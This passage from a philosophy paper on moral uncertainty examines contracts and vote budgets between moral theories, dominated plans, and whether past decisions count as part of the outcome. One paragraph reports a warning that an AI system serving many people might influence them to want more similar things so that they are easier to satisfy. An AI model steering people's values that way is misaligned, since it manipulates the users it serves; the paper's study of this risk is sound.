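This solution makes it hard for the agent to keep to a plan. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of receiving 100 more. One use of the later money would be disastrous on T1. T1's owner therefore gives up its share of the present money in return for a promise that 75 of the later units will go to T1's favoured use. If the money arrives, the agent has to recalculate the contract as if she had always known it would, and T1's favoured use gets only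 55 units instead of the promised 75.

The contract set out what to do if the money arrived, so an agent who recalculates it when the money arrives is abandoning her plan after news that the plan allowed for. An insurer would do the same if it recalculated a policy after a fire as though everyone had known the fire was coming. With the example's figures, keeping the contract has an expected value of about 36 on T1, and having no contract has 0. A contract that she will recalculate has −33, so on T1 it would have been better not to make it.

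In Case Two, the same method leads to a dominated plan. At node *a*, Alice's present evidence rules out node *b*, so the owners can't trade one node against the other. The partial view's owner has 60% of the lottery tickets, so Alice in effect tosses the weighted coin that already failed in this case. Her plan is worth 3.64 on each view, which is less than going down at both nodes.

AI systems that serve many people face a corresponding problem, because those people's values may change. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) discusses Klassen and colleagues' point that a range of answers may represent a population now but not later. Klassen and colleagues also warn that a system might influence people to want more similar things, because that would make them easier to satisfy. We found no work from 2025 or 2026 that gives moral theories a record of past decisions and tests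 how an agent handles a change in its credences.

### Is the past part of the outcome?

Separability allows a choice to depend on what has happened but not on options that are no longer available, so whether a record violates it depends on what the record contains. Suppose T2 received 0 yesterday. A record of totals has the same entry whether or not Alice could have given T2 a 1. A record of losses gives T2 a claim only if Alice could have given it more, so her choice today violates separability by depending on an option she no longer has.

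Vote budgets have the same problem. Suppose two agents reach the same situation by the same actions, but one had to spend half of a theory's votes to block an option that the other never faced. Their remaining budgets differ, so they may now choose differently because of that option.

Even a record of totals needs a baseline, because adding 7 to all of a theory's values would add 7 to its recorded total at every decision without changing the theory. If Alice measures gains from the worst available option, the record again depends on what she could have done. She could use a fixed baseline, such as the value of doing nothing, but she would have to choose one for each theory.

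With a fixed baseline, Alice can treat her past as part of the outcome, as the first rescue was when she considered shooting the second skier. In that case, however, the theory itself gave the second rescue less value because of the first, whereas neither T1 nor T2 gives any value to how often she has followed the other. If she thinks it is good in itself to have given each theory its turn, she can add this as a further value to her weighted sum. She would then have to decide how much choiceworthiness on T1 or T2 to give up for it.
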